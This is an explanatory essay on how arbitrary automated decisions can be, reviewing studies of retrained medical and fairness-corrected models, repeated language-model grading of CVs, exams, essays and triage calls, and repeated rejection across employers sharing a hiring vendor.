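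Among models of one type that predicted colorectal cancer about equally well, a single patient's predicted risk ranged from 1.5 to 51 per cent. This spread may not have changed a decision, because the cut-off was about 1.5 per cent, the share of patients who developed the cancer, and even the lowest score was roughly at that level. In the lung cancer task, two decision trees gave noticeably different scores but classified every patient the same way.

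Vereijken and colleagues compared each model's decisions with those of the model tuned on AUROC, and most pairs agreed on more than 70 per cent of patients. From this they calculate that about 13,002 of 43,342 patients in the lung cancer task would be classified differently. That number is 30 per cent of the test group, so for most pairs it is closer to an upper limit than to a count.

The 180 models also varied in quality. For one type, the three versions that ranked patients best had the least accurate risk estimates, and the rest ranked patients at least 10 per cent worse. Vereijken and colleagues cite an assessment under which only a few of the measures they tried both reward accurate probabilities and concentrate on the scores that matter for treatment. They advise against tuning on extreme measures such as recall, the share of future patients that a model catches, because a model can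 do well on it by flagging nearly everyone. A careful developer would therefore have had reason to discard many of the 180. The clearer evidence comes from the two types of model whose overall performance often hardly changed with the tuning measure, even though individual patients' scores did change.

### Students before and after a fairness correction

Long and colleagues used student data to test whether correcting a model for group fairness makes it more or less arbitrary. One dataset follows American high-school students, 14,509 of them after cleaning, and the task is to predict whether a student's ninth-grade marks are above the median. The other covers 50,000 candidates for Brazil's national college entrance exam, and the task is to predict whether a candidate scores in the upper half. The researchers trained each model ten times with different random seeds, then applied standard methods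 that reduce the gap in error rates between racial groups.

In the main illustration, a student-performance task, the ten original models mostly agreed. After the correction, predictions were consistent for roughly half of the students, but for 20 per cent they were comparable to a coin flip. The usual measures of accuracy and fairness did not show this. On the Brazilian exam, the corrections cut the error gap between groups from 0.28 to 0.04 and lowered accuracy only from 67 to 66 per cent. An education ministry that looked only at those numbers would think the corrections had made predictions fairer with almost no loss of accuracy.

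Part of the effect comes from how the corrections work. One method trains a series of models and produces a classifier that decides partly at random, with scores mostly close to 0 or 1, so a student can get nearly 0 with one seed and nearly 1 with another. Another method changes decisions for people near the cut-off, whose results were already the least stable, in favour of the disadvantaged group and against the other. Under both methods, scores varied less than before for about half of the Brazilian candidates and much more for the other half.

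A third method produced models that agreed on about 90 per cent of the candidates, which Long and colleagues see as no cause for concern. In the American data, loose and strict corrections by the same method led to about the same amount of variation. Both findings suggest that the choice of method matters more than the amount of fairness a developer asks for. The 20 per cent figure therefore applies to certain corrections on a certain task, not to group fairness in general.

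### Why some studies report little disagreement

Cooper and colleagues repeatedly retrained models on different samples of standard research datasets and found that predictions for some people were close to random. Singh and Castillo found that their Catalan prison models agreed far more than they would in the worst case. They conclude that individuals can face little arbitrariness even when many models are equally accurate.

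The disagreement between the studies shrinks when the same measures are set side by side.

| Task and study | Models | Average error of one model | Two random models disagree | At least one model dissents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells, most stable architecture (Lockfisch and colleagues) | 50 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| Breast ultrasound, least stable architecture (Lockfisch and colleagues) | 50 | 11.5% | 11% | 50% |
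| Reoffending in Catalonia (Singh and Castillo) | 78 | about 35% | 9% | about 30% |

Two models picked at random disagree about as often in the prison study as in the least stable of the medical ones. The prison models look steadier than they are because Singh and Castillo stress the 91 per cent of cases on which a pair agrees, while Lockfisch and colleagues stress the 50 per cent on which at least one model disagrees. The real difference is that the prison models are wrong about three times as often as the breast models. This leaves them far more room to disagree, but their mistakes mostly overlap.

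The way Singh and Castillo built their models probably contributed to the agreement. All 78 learned from the same set of about 10,000 past releases, so the experiment leaves out variation from using a different sample. Every model also had to have similar error rates across groups and follow the rule that an unfavourable fact can never lower a prisoner's risk score. The agreement does not contradict the results on students, because the two studies imposed fairness differently. The prison models had to meet the fairness requirement during a search that also kept them close to the best accuracy, whereas Long and colleagues applied separate corrections to models that already differed by random seed.

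About 560 of the 1,881 prisoners in the test group, all released in 2019, would have received a different prediction from at least one of the 78 models. At 30 per cent, arbitrary predictions are encouragingly uncommon in this system, but the predictions for those 560 prisoners still depend on which model is used.

### From a changed score to a changed treatment

All of these experiments ran on stored records, and no doctor or school used the retrained models to treat a patient or place a student. They establish the first link, that an output about a person can depend on something unrelated to that person, and they measure how often it does. Lockfisch and colleagues state that they did not assess the effect on clinical decisions or patients' health.

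Pate and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing a real decision, because doctors did use QRISK2 to prescribe statins. But their models only imitate the official score, since they used a different database and defined some risk factors differently. National guidance also told doctors to treat the score as approximate and apply their own judgement. In the researchers' experience, doctors regularly let the score guide treatment anyway, and confusion remained about how to interpret it. It is unknown how many of the patients whose scores changed would have received a different prescription.

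A changed decision need not leave patients worse off as a group, either. Riley and colleagues pointed out in the 2023 paper that prescribing statins above a 10 per cent cut-off may lower the national rate of heart disease even if individual scores are unstable. Patients who narrowly miss the cut-off are the ones harmed by the instability, and this harm does not appear in the national figures.

The experiments also count each person once, so they don't show whether a patient left out by one model would be left out again at the next hospital or the next review. The QRISK2 case gives some reason to worry, because guidance recommended one formula for the whole country, and a patient who changed surgeries would normally have been scored with the same one. Finding out whether the same people are left out repeatedly would require records that follow individuals from one decision-maker to another.

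## Experiments that give a language model the same case twice

Employers, schools and clinics that use a large language model usually pay for access to one that another company trained. They send it a CV, an exam paper or a description of a patient, along with instructions, and act on the reply. Researchers can measure how arbitrary such a system's decisions are without retraining the model. They send it the same case several times, or once in its original wording and once reworded, and count how often the decision changes.

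### Settings that users cannot fix

A language model picks each token partly at random, based on the tokens before it, so a small difference early in an answer can change the verdict at the end. Suppose a model explains its reasoning and then rates an applicant's experience from 0 to 4. Given the same CV twice, it might write in one run that she has done "most" of the job's tasks and rate her a 3, and in the other that she has done "a few" and rate her a 2.

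A lower temperature makes such differences rarer, but providers of newer models often don't let users lower it. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol at the default temperature, because OpenAI's service accepts another value only if the user switches off the model's reasoning, the text it generates before it answers. The service also has no setting for the random seed.

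Temperature is only part of the reason a model scores the same case differently each time. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 11 models score the same essays repeatedly at temperatures of 0.7 and 0. The higher temperature accounted for 38 to 100 per cent of the variation between repeated scores, depending on the model. At temperature 0, one model gave identical scores every time, but more than half of the variation remained for some others.

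Sunkavalli had every model score the same 12 essays at the start, middle and end of the study, because a provider may replace a model without changing its name. Partway through, Claude Sonnet 4 was withdrawn by its provider, and requests for it to score the essays failed. A school that had graded half of its essays with that model would have had to grade the rest with another.

### Seven readings of 572 CVs

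*Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* tested hiring decisions on 572 real CVs from a public collection, so the test affected no real applications. The CVs came from 11 occupations, with 41 to 65 CVs in each, and the researchers matched each occupation with one job description. They sent each CV to the models seven times without changing it. Each time, the model rated the applicant on seven criteria, and a fixed formula converted the ratings into a score from 0 to 100. For example, required skills were rated from 0 to 4 and worth up to 30 points, so a rating one level lower reduced the score by 7.5 points. The researchers labelled a CV a fit if it scored 50 or more.

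GPT-6.1 Sol gave a CV a different label from its usual one 1.7 per cent of the time. For the cheaper GPT-6 Luna, the figure was 5.6 per cent, and it would have been at most 6.0 per cent with any other cut-off between 5 and 95.

These percentages count labels, and the share of applicants affected is larger. Over seven runs of 572 CVs, GPT-6 Luna gave 4,004 labels, of which about 224 were unusual. If each affected CV got one unusual label, 39 per cent of applicants received conflicting labels. If each got three, the most possible out of seven, 13 per cent did. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the range is 4 to 12 per cent.

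For each pool, the researchers then took the five CVs with the highest average score over the seven runs as the reference shortlist and checked how many of them each run left out. On average, a run of GPT-6.1 Sol left out 18.3 per cent and a run of GPT-6 Luna left out 29.6 per cent.

Ranking is less stable because the cut-off for a shortlist is the fifth-best score rather than a fixed value, and strong applicants for the same job often have nearly the same score. The models also use few rating levels, so many applicants tie exactly.

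Repeated scores for the same CV had an average standard deviation of 1.4 points with GPT-6.1 Sol and 4.1 with GPT-6 Luna. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve and two applicants, one on each side of fifth place, have average scores one point apart. The standard deviation of the difference between their scores is √2 times that of either score, so the weaker applicant would finish ahead in about 31 per cent of runs with Sol and 43 per cent with Luna. An applicant whose average score is five points above a fixed cut-off would fall below it in about 11 per cent of runs with Luna and almost never with Sol.

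The 1.7 and 18.3 per cent figures also differ partly because they cover different groups. The label figure covers all 572 applicants, most of them far from the cut-off, while the shortlist figure covers only the 55 who were shortlisted. When one of them drops out, another applicant takes the place. Counting both, a run of GPT-6 Luna changes the shortlist status of about 33 applicants, or 5.7 per cent of all 572, which is almost the same as its label figure. A run of GPT-6.1 Sol changes about 20, or 3.5 per cent, twice its label figure. Ranking thus concentrates the instability on the strongest applicants, who would otherwise have the most reason to expect an interview.

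The same instability makes bias harder to detect. When the researchers added a line to the CVs giving the applicant's name, gender, ethnicity or region of origin, GPT-6 Luna dropped 25 to 50 per cent of the shortlisted applicants, depending on the line. It had already dropped 29.6 per cent when rerun on the unchanged CVs.

The test also covered two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. JEV changed 0.7 per cent of labels and 2.9 per cent of shortlist places between runs. Laya gave identical results all seven times, but on a second collection of CVs with known labels, it ranked a suitable applicant above an unsuitable one only 52 per cent of the time, where guessing would achieve 50. Adding the single line about the applicant also pushed between 12 and 24 per cent of Laya's shortlisted applicants out of the top five.

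The other three models did better on that second collection, at 63 to 65 per cent, but still made many errors. At its best cut-off, GPT-6.1 Sol rejected 54 per cent of the suitable applicants. Its labels rarely change between runs, so most of these people would probably be rejected again.

### The same qualifications in other words

Chen and Xiao tested whether a model responds to how a resume is written, which sending it an identical resume twice cannot show. They rewrote their fictional candidates' resumes in four other forms without changing the facts. For each of 17 occupations, they had created two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified candidates. A model scored each resume separately, and they recorded which candidate in each pair scored higher. They then repeated each comparison with both resumes in another form.

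Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, changed 29.6 per cent of these results, and Mistral 7B changed 41.4 per cent. Across the models in the main comparison, the rate ranged from 28.5 to 45.6 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B was unstable even though it was the best at telling candidates apart, scoring the stronger one higher in 78 per cent of cases.

These rates overstate how often a rewrite would reverse a clear preference. A change from a narrow lead to a tie counts as a flip, and about a fifth of the comparisons were between equally qualified candidates, where a slight change in score can cause a flip. Even if every comparison between equals had flipped, Llama 3.1 8B must have changed at least 11 per cent of the results for unequal candidates, and Mistral at least 26 per cent. Chen and Xiao do not report how often scoring the unchanged resumes again altered the result, so some of the flips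 may be run-to-run variation.

With Qwen2.5 7B, one of the weaker models, wordier text changed 25 per cent of the results, paragraphs instead of bullet points 38 per cent, prose polished by an AI tool 40 per cent, and the scrambled layout left by faulty text extraction 47 per cent. Applicants can choose their own wording, but they usually don't see the text that an employer's software extracts from their file.

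The form of the question also matters. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) gave four open models 210 fictional resumes for 14 jobs in India. For each job, they started with a resume that met all the requirements, then made versions without some required qualifications and versions with extra desirable ones. Each model judged every resume 20 times at temperature 0, in several formats.

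Scores from 0 to 100 reflected changes in qualifications better than yes-or-no decisions did. When the researchers removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's resume, the average score from the model MiniMax-M3 fell from 72.0 to 59.5. The same model said yes to both versions every time when asked whether to shortlist the candidate. An auditor who only repeated the yes-or-no question would have found the model perfectly consistent, without learning that its decisions ignored three missing requirements.

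An employer that uses scores has to choose a cut-off, and the right one depends on the model. Roy and colleagues looked for the cut-off that best reproduced each model's yes-or-no decisions. It was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra, and 73 for both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. A score of 60 therefore usually corresponds to an interview with the first two models and a rejection with the other two. An employer that changed supplier and kept the old cut-off could reject people the previous system would have passed, even though its standards had not changed.

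When the researchers showed the four models two resumes together and asked for the stronger one, all of them chose it more often if it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra chose it 58 per cent more often, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 45 per cent more often. Both picked the stronger resume less than half the time when it came first. With four resumes, the strongest was most likely to be chosen when it came last. This arbitrary preference could put the same people at a disadvantage in every comparison if, for example, an employer's software always listed applicants by surname.

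### Marks that depend on the run or the model

The most detailed test of repeated grading in education is Schaus and Ronval's *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). They regraded the June 2026 mathematics entrance exam for civil engineering students in the French-speaking part of Belgium. Human markers had already set the official marks. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash received an image of each handwritten answer and a list of criteria, such as using the correct formula, and decided whether the answer met each one. Ordinary software then added up the points. They had Gemini grade the geometry paper, which had 28 criteria and 40 points, four times for all 435 candidates.

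The model reached the same verdict in all four runs on 97 per cent of the criteria. A candidate's total depends on all 28 criteria, so small differences add up, and only 49 per cent of candidates got the same total every time. But the gap between a candidate's highest and lowest totals averaged only about one point. At the pass mark of 20, 412 candidates, or 94.7 per cent, got the same result all four times. The other 23, whose average mark was 19.88, passed in some runs and failed in others.

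Whether these 23 people passed the paper would have depended only on the run. But the differences between the model and the human markers affected more people. Two runs picked at random give different results for 12 to 15 candidates, while a single run differed from the official result for about 35. In trigonometry, which the researchers did not rerun, the model's result differed from the official one for 65 of 442 candidates. Some of the largest gaps came from human error. On a few papers, for instance, a marker had clicked the wrong box and given full credit for a blank answer.

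Human marking varies too, so perfect consistency is the wrong standard for a machine. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) describes Estonia's national exam, in which two people mark each upper secondary essay independently. A third person marks the essay if their marks differ by more than 30 per cent, which happened with 5.5 per cent of essays in 2023 and 8.5 per cent in 2024. More than half of the appeals led to a higher mark, although fewer than 100 students appealed each year, presumably those with the best grounds. Compared with this variation between human markers, a typical change of one point in 40 between a model's runs is small.

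Other grading systems are less consistent. In *Beyond Unit Tests*, Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro (2026) had four OpenAI models each grade homework from 23 students on a machine-learning course five times. The homework was submitted as notebooks, which combine code, charts and written analysis. GPT-4.1, which allows a temperature of 0, gave 15 of the 23 students the same total every time, and no student's total varied by more than one point. GPT-5, which does not allow a temperature below 1, gave only three students the same total every time, and one student's total varied by five points.

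Hajizada and colleagues attribute the difference largely to temperature. But the two models differ in other ways, and GPT-4.1 mini, which also allows temperature 0, gave only 11 students the same total each time. The percentages are rough because there were so few students, but the test shows that a newer model can be less repeatable than the one it replaces. Instructors on the course reviewed every mark before releasing it.

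In Sunkavalli's preregistered audit, marks varied far more between models than between runs of the same model. Twelve models each scored 977 Brazilian practice essays three times on the 1,000-point scale of the national college entrance exam. On average, the most lenient model, Llama 3.3 70B, gave 30 points more than human markers, and the most severe, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave 189 points fewer, a gap of 219 points between the two models.

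Sunkavalli also divided the total variation in scores by source. Scoring the same essay again with the same model accounted for 7.8 per cent of it, a standard deviation of about 43 points. The choice of model accounted for 32 per cent, or about 88 points, including differences in how the models scored particular essays and topics. A student's score would usually change more if the school chose a different model than if it ran the same model again.

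Whether the choice is arbitrary depends on how the school compares the models. All 12 ranked the essays about equally well, with correlations with the human marks between 0.47 and 0.56. Developers often select a grading model by such measures, and a school that did so would have had little reason to prefer any one of them. A school that compared the marks themselves would have found a typical error of 243 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 165 to 167 points for the four most accurate models, whose average marks lie within 40 points of each other. A careful school could have ruled out the most severe models, so the arbitrary part of the difference is closer to 40 points than to 219.

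Moving to a newer version of a model can change marks just as much. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, each pair from one company, and average marks shifted in all five. They fell by 133 points from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, so a student who handed in the same essay before and after that upgrade would on average appear to have got worse. Marks rose by 125 points from Amazon's Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite, and shifted by between 19 and 71 points in the other three pairs.

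Nine of these 12 models were reliable enough by the usual standard with a single scoring, and the other three needed two, but consistent marks could still be wrong. At a pass mark of 600, 56 per cent of the essays in the collection had a passing human mark but a failing one from Nova Lite. Averaging several runs makes such marks steadier but no closer to the human ones.

The Brazilian marks are an uncertain standard because they came from websites that correct practice essays, and each essay has only one mark. But a set of English essays, each marked by two trained people, gave a similar result. If the second person's marks are treated as correct, the first person wrongly failed 4 per cent of all the essays and the median model 66 per cent.

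### Treatment dilemmas and urgent calls

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* that language models were very consistent on medical decisions with no single right answer. They wrote 50 cases in which a doctor must choose between two defensible options, such as holding a psychiatric patient against their will or letting them go home. Each of 12 models answered every case ten times at temperature 1.0, and 25 American physicians answered every case once.

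The researchers measured disagreement with entropy. If a share *p* of the answers favour one option, the entropy is

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

Entropy is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. A split of nine to one gives 0.47. For 11 of the 12 models, the median entropy over the 50 cases was 0, so each of these models made the same recommendation all ten times on at least half of the cases. The physicians' median was 0.855, equivalent to a split of 18 to 7. The models were no less consistent on the cases that divided the physicians most.

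This comparison may exaggerate how consistent the models are relative to physicians, because it sets ten answers from one model against one answer from each of 25 people. A physician who answered the same case ten times might also be consistent. It is fairer to compare a panel of physicians with a panel of models, and Chandak and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups in how much their members' priorities varied. Four of the models gave the patient's autonomy a weight of only 6 to 13 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for the physicians as a group. The advice a patient receives may therefore depend on which model the clinic has bought, and asking the same model again would seldom reveal this.

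Chandak and colleagues also tested rewording on three models. Rerunning the original cases changed 3 per cent of the decisions, and paraphrasing the ethically important sentences changed fewer than 9 per cent, even when the paraphrase replaced every word. Reversing the ethical content of those sentences changed 23 per cent. Rewording affected these models much less than the models Chen and Xiao tested on resumes. The models in this study are newer and larger, but the tasks also differ, since choosing between two treatments does not depend on small gaps between separately produced scores.

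Triage, deciding how urgently a patient needs care, has answers that experts accept as correct. Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, gave GPT-5.2 a set of 50 notes like those nurses take when patients telephone for advice. They submitted each note ten times and asked for one of five levels of urgency. The answer changed at least once for 10 of the notes. The model was right every time for 28 and wrong every time for 12.

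The model was wrong in 34 per cent of its answers, and the 12 notes that it always got wrong account for about 70 per cent of those errors. A caller with one of these 12 complaints could ring back repeatedly and get the same bad advice. In a separate single run, most of the errors overstated the urgency, which sends people to an emergency department when they could wait. The model understated the urgency of 4 per cent of the notes.

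Janiszewski and colleagues tested the plain model as a baseline for their own system. In that system, GPT-5.2 answers the questions in a nurses' guideline one by one, and a fixed rule turns the answers into a recommendation, much as software added up the criteria in the Belgian exam. Over ten runs, the system's recommendation changed for three of the 50 notes, and no note got a wrong recommendation every time. The comparison favours the new system, because the guideline's publisher wrote the notes to test particular questions in the guideline. On two outside collections of cases, the system's accuracy fell to 41 and 58 per cent, partly because those cases left out details that the guideline asks for.

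### Comparing the rates

These studies ran the models different numbers of times. The share of people whose decision changed at least once rises with every extra run, but the share who get different decisions in two runs does not, so the table gives both. The figures for two runs and the ranges for CVs are calculated from the published results.

| Decision | Model | Runs | Decision changed at least once | Two runs disagree |
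|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV fits the job or not | GPT-6.1 Sol | 7 | 4–12% | 2–3% |
| CV fits the job or not | GPT-6 Luna | 7 | 13–39% | 7–11% |
| Pass or fail in geometry | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4 | 5% | 3% |
| Urgency of a call, five levels | GPT-5.2 | 10 | 20% | about 8% |

In these tests, two runs of the same language model give different results for about 2 to 11 per cent of people. In experiments by Lockfisch and colleagues, retrained versions of one medical image model gave different results for about 0.4 to 11 per cent of images, so rerunning a language model can change about as many decisions as retraining a conventional model. The rates are not enough to rank the fields, because each comes from one or two models, one set of cases and one cut-off. Even with the same CVs and instructions, the rates for GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol differ by a factor of about three.

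Run-to-run variation alone would rarely keep a strong applicant off every shortlist. If she has a 30 per cent chance of missing the shortlist in each run and applies to five employers that all use the same model, the chance that she misses all five is about 0.2 per cent. A consistent misreading of her CV, however, could keep her off all five shortlists.

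## Studies that follow one applicant across many screeners

To find out whether several decision-makers reject the same people, researchers need records that identify the same person at several institutions. Employers seldom pool such records, but a company that screens applicants for many employers already collects them.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyses the records of one such company, pymetrics. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. One of the researchers, Kathleen Creel, had warned of this kind of exclusion in her philosophical work with Hellman. Pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not edit or veto their findings.

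### From games to a recommendation

An applicant to one of these employers plays 12 or 16 online games on the pymetrics platform. Pymetrics built the games to measure traits such as processing speed, trust, planning and willingness to take risks. Twelve of them are the same for every position. Software turns the way she plays into a long list of numbers, called gameplay features, and stores them. If she applies to another pymetrics client within 330 days, the software reuses the stored features.

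Pymetrics trains a separate model for each client. The positive examples are the gameplay features of at least 50 people who already do the job for that client, and the negative examples are random profiles from pymetrics's own database. The model estimates whether an applicant plays more like the client's employees or more like everyone else. It gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the software recommends those who score above 0.5. On average, 41.8 per cent of applications fell below that cut-off.

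The employer then decides whom to interview. Bommasani and colleagues count "do not recommend" as a rejection, because each position attracted 2,404 applications on average, too many for recruiters to read. They did not see what recruiters did with the recommendations, and some clients received them in three or five bands instead of two. They therefore assume the second link, from output to decision, though the assumption is reasonable.

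Some of the arbitrariness in this system changes from one employer to the next. A model that learns from 50 employees may depend heavily on who those employees are, as Riley and colleagues' heart-attack model depended on which 500 patients they used to build it. Each employer supplies different employees, so an applicant who has bad luck of this kind with one employer may not have it with the next.

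Pymetrics reuses an applicant's stored features, so if the insurance clerk plays the games after a night shift and reacts slowly, those slow reactions go into every pymetrics model that scores her over the next 330 days. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier criticism of the stability of personality tests but did not measure how much a person's gameplay changes from one sitting to another.

The researchers also found 42 models that served more than one company, and 142 pairs of employers had at least one model in common. Within the 330 days, a rejection by a shared model at one company guarantees a rejection at the other. This affected few people, because few applied to two companies that shared a model. Most people who applied more than once were screened by different models that used the same stored features.

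### The rate that chance would produce

The evidence on repeated rejection comes from the 534,180 people who applied to two or more positions. The other applicants, about 84 per cent of the total, applied only once.

Some of them would fail everywhere even if every position decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues calculate this independence baseline from the share of applicants that each position accepts, *s*ⱼ. For *N* people who each made the same number of applications, the expected share who fail everywhere is

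baseline = (1/*N*) × Σᵢ Πⱼ (1 − *s*ⱼ)

The product covers the positions to which person *i* applied. It is the probability that every application would be rejected if each position had a different, randomly chosen applicant.

Suppose, as a simplification, that every position independently rejected applicants at the average rate of 41.8 per cent. The chance of being rejected from all four of four positions would be 0.418⁴, or about 3 per cent, and from all ten of ten positions 0.418¹⁰, or about 0.02 per cent. The actual rates were 10 per cent and 4 per cent. Of the 35,712 people who applied to four positions, about 3,600 were rejected from all of them, compared with an expected 1,100 or so. Only 522 people applied to ten positions, and about 21 of them were rejected from all ten, compared with an expected number of almost zero.

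The simplification could mislead, because positions reject people at different rates. Suppose half of the applicants apply only to positions that reject 20 per cent, and the other half only to positions that reject 64 per cent. The average rejection rate is still 42 per cent, but more than 8 per cent of people would be rejected all four times, purely because of where they applied. Bommasani and colleagues' baseline rules out this explanation, since it uses the rates of the positions that each person chose. The actual rate of being rejected every time was still higher than the baseline for every number of applications, and the probability that chance alone would produce the difference was below 0.001.

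Each further application also helped less than it would have if rejections were independent. If they were, and the rejection rate stayed at 41.8 per cent, each extra application would cut the share of people rejected everywhere by 58 per cent. Between four and ten applications, the actual share fell by about 14 per cent with each extra application.

Average differences between racial groups are too small to explain the excess. Among applicants who reported their race, the models recommended 58.3 per cent of applications from white people and 52.5 per cent of those from Black people, the lowest rate of the four main groups. Even at the Black applicants' rejection rate of 47.5 per cent, independent decisions would reject only 5 per cent of people all four times.

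The averages hide larger gaps at particular positions. US regulators look for adverse impact, a statistically significant gap in which a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's. When all positions were pooled, no group fell below that threshold. When positions were examined separately, 10.6 per cent had an adverse impact on Black applicants and 5.3 per cent on Asian applicants. These positions received 26 per cent of all applications from Black people and 15 per cent of those from Asian people. An audit that pools data from a vendor's clients, as New York's guidance appears to allow, would miss these gaps.

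### How many applications it takes

People who failed everywhere they applied may have applied to the wrong jobs. Each pymetrics model always gives the same features the same score, so Bommasani and colleagues could check what would have happened if people had applied elsewhere. They drew 1,000 applicants at random, and pymetrics ran the stored features of 939 of them through 495 models.

The least successful applicant was recommended by 52 of the 495 models, or about 11 per cent, so no one failed with all of them. But if that applicant applied to ten jobs, each screened by a different one of these models chosen at random, she would still have about a one in three chance of failing with all ten.

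Nobody applies to every kind of job in every country, so the researchers also tested a more realistic set of models for each applicant. They started with the models that had scored the applicant, then added every model that had scored anyone else scored by one of those. This raised the average from 1.23 models per person to 145. They then drew models at random from each person's set. It took 25 models for the share of people who failed with every model drawn to fall below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the models' results had been independent.

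The figure of 25 is an average over people with very different chances. The applicant with 52 recommendations would need to apply to almost 60 randomly chosen models to reduce her own risk of getting no recommendations to 0.1 per cent. A recommendation only puts her in front of a recruiter, who may turn her down.

### Weak applicants or a shared screener

Bommasani and colleagues attribute the excess to many employers depending on one vendor. The independence baseline can't establish this on its own, because it assumes all applicants to a position are interchangeable, and real applicants differ.

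An invented example with no shared screener produces the same figures. Suppose that 16 per cent of applicants suit few of the jobs on offer and have an 87 per cent chance of rejection at each position, while the other 84 per cent have a 33 per cent chance. Each employer uses its own method and decides independently. Overall, employers reject 42 per cent of applications. Among people who apply to four positions, the share who fail at all of them is

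0.16 × 0.87⁴ + 0.84 × 0.33⁴ ≈ 10 per cent

and among people who apply to ten positions it is

0.16 × 0.87¹⁰ + 0.84 × 0.33¹⁰ ≈ 4 per cent

The rates in the pymetrics data could come from careful employers who independently recognise the same unsuitable people, or from one vendor that repeatedly misjudges the same people. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no outside measure of applicants' ability or of how well the models pick good employees.

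Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) prove in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that any pattern of agreement between models can look independent if the baseline allows for enough differences between cases. If the baseline allows for none, almost any agreement looks excessive. Whoever chooses the baseline has to judge which differences are legitimate reasons for agreement, because the data can't determine this.

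To support their baseline of independent decisions, Bommasani and colleagues used an experiment in which many different employers screened applications. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to jobs at 108 large companies and recorded which ones led to contact from the employer. Bommasani and colleagues treated resumes with the same name and the same few personal details as one applicant, and counted how many of these applicants heard from no employer. The results fit the baseline well. Among those who applied four times, 28.9 per cent heard nothing, against a baseline of 33.3 per cent. Among the 124 who applied ten times, 3.2 per cent heard nothing, against 6.4 per cent.

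The design of this comparison makes a finding of independence more likely. Kline and colleagues made their resumes about equally appealing to each employer, so that differences in contact would reflect traits such as race, gender and age. Their fictitious applicants therefore included no weak ones for several employers to recognise. The traits that carried over from one application to the next had small effects. For example, a distinctively Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. Real applicants differ in experience, and some would probably have been rejected repeatedly even by 108 companies that chose their own methods.

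Kline and colleagues studied entry-level jobs in the United States, where about a quarter of applications led to contact, while pymetrics screened people around the world for jobs up to director level and recommended more than half of them. Bommasani and colleagues' measure adjusts for the overall success rate, but no adjustment can make up for the fictitious applicants being less varied than real ones.

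Two other tests would be more informative. One would compare several vendors' verdicts on the same real people, or compare the verdicts with later job performance. The other could use records that pymetrics already holds. Anyone who came back after more than 330 days had to play the games again. If their results varied more than those of people who applied twice within 330 days, the difference would suggest how much of the repetition in results comes from a single sitting, which is the part most plausibly arbitrary. The comparison would need some care, since people also change in a year.

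If a researcher estimated each person's ability from pymetrics scores alone and then looked for any remaining agreement, the estimate would hide pymetrics's mistakes. Jo and colleagues encountered a similar problem with language models when they estimated how hard each exam question was from the models' own answers. When they included only models from OpenAI, the excess agreement disappeared, because the calculation treated every mistake the models shared as a sign that the question was hard. The agreement reappeared as they added models from other companies.

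### Different language models, similar mistakes

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues note in *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary of their study, that vendors are now building screening tools on language models and that much about their effects remains unclear. In theory, employers could avoid sharing a screener by choosing models from different companies. How much this protects applicants depends on whether the models make different mistakes.

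Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 four-option exam questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. On a second collection, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the rate was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent at random. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

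The researchers then tested 20 models on hiring. They took 60 resumes and 30 job descriptions from public collections, had each model rate every combination from 1 to 10, and rated 450 of the combinations themselves. The models' deviations from the human ratings were strongly correlated, at about 0.65 for a typical pair of models from different companies, so when one model was too harsh on an applicant, another usually was too.

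Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 firms that all have the same vacancy and interview the top quarter of the 60 applicants. If the firms ranked people at random, an applicant would have a 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 per cent, chance of being rejected by all 20. If they all used one model, they would interview the same 15 people and exclude the other 75 per cent. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent of applicants still got no interview from any of the 20.

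Using several models therefore helped a lot, but far less than it would have if their decisions had been independent. Some of the 20 per cent may deserve their result. The 60 resumes came from three fields (general IT, web development, and consulting and finance), so a firm that wanted a web developer also received resumes from accountants. Kim and colleagues accept that some exclusion may be reasonable where a resume is clearly a poor fit.

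They also simulated a market in which 30 firms each fill one job from 60 applicants, who can each take only one. Half of the applicants end up without work whatever the firms do. With a single shared model, the people who got jobs did better, because several firms wanted them and they could choose. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) use this fixed number of jobs to question whether shared screening is objectionable at all.

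The shared model made extra applications less useful. When firms ranked people at random, someone who applied to 30 firms was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one. When all the firms used the same model, she was only about twice as likely.

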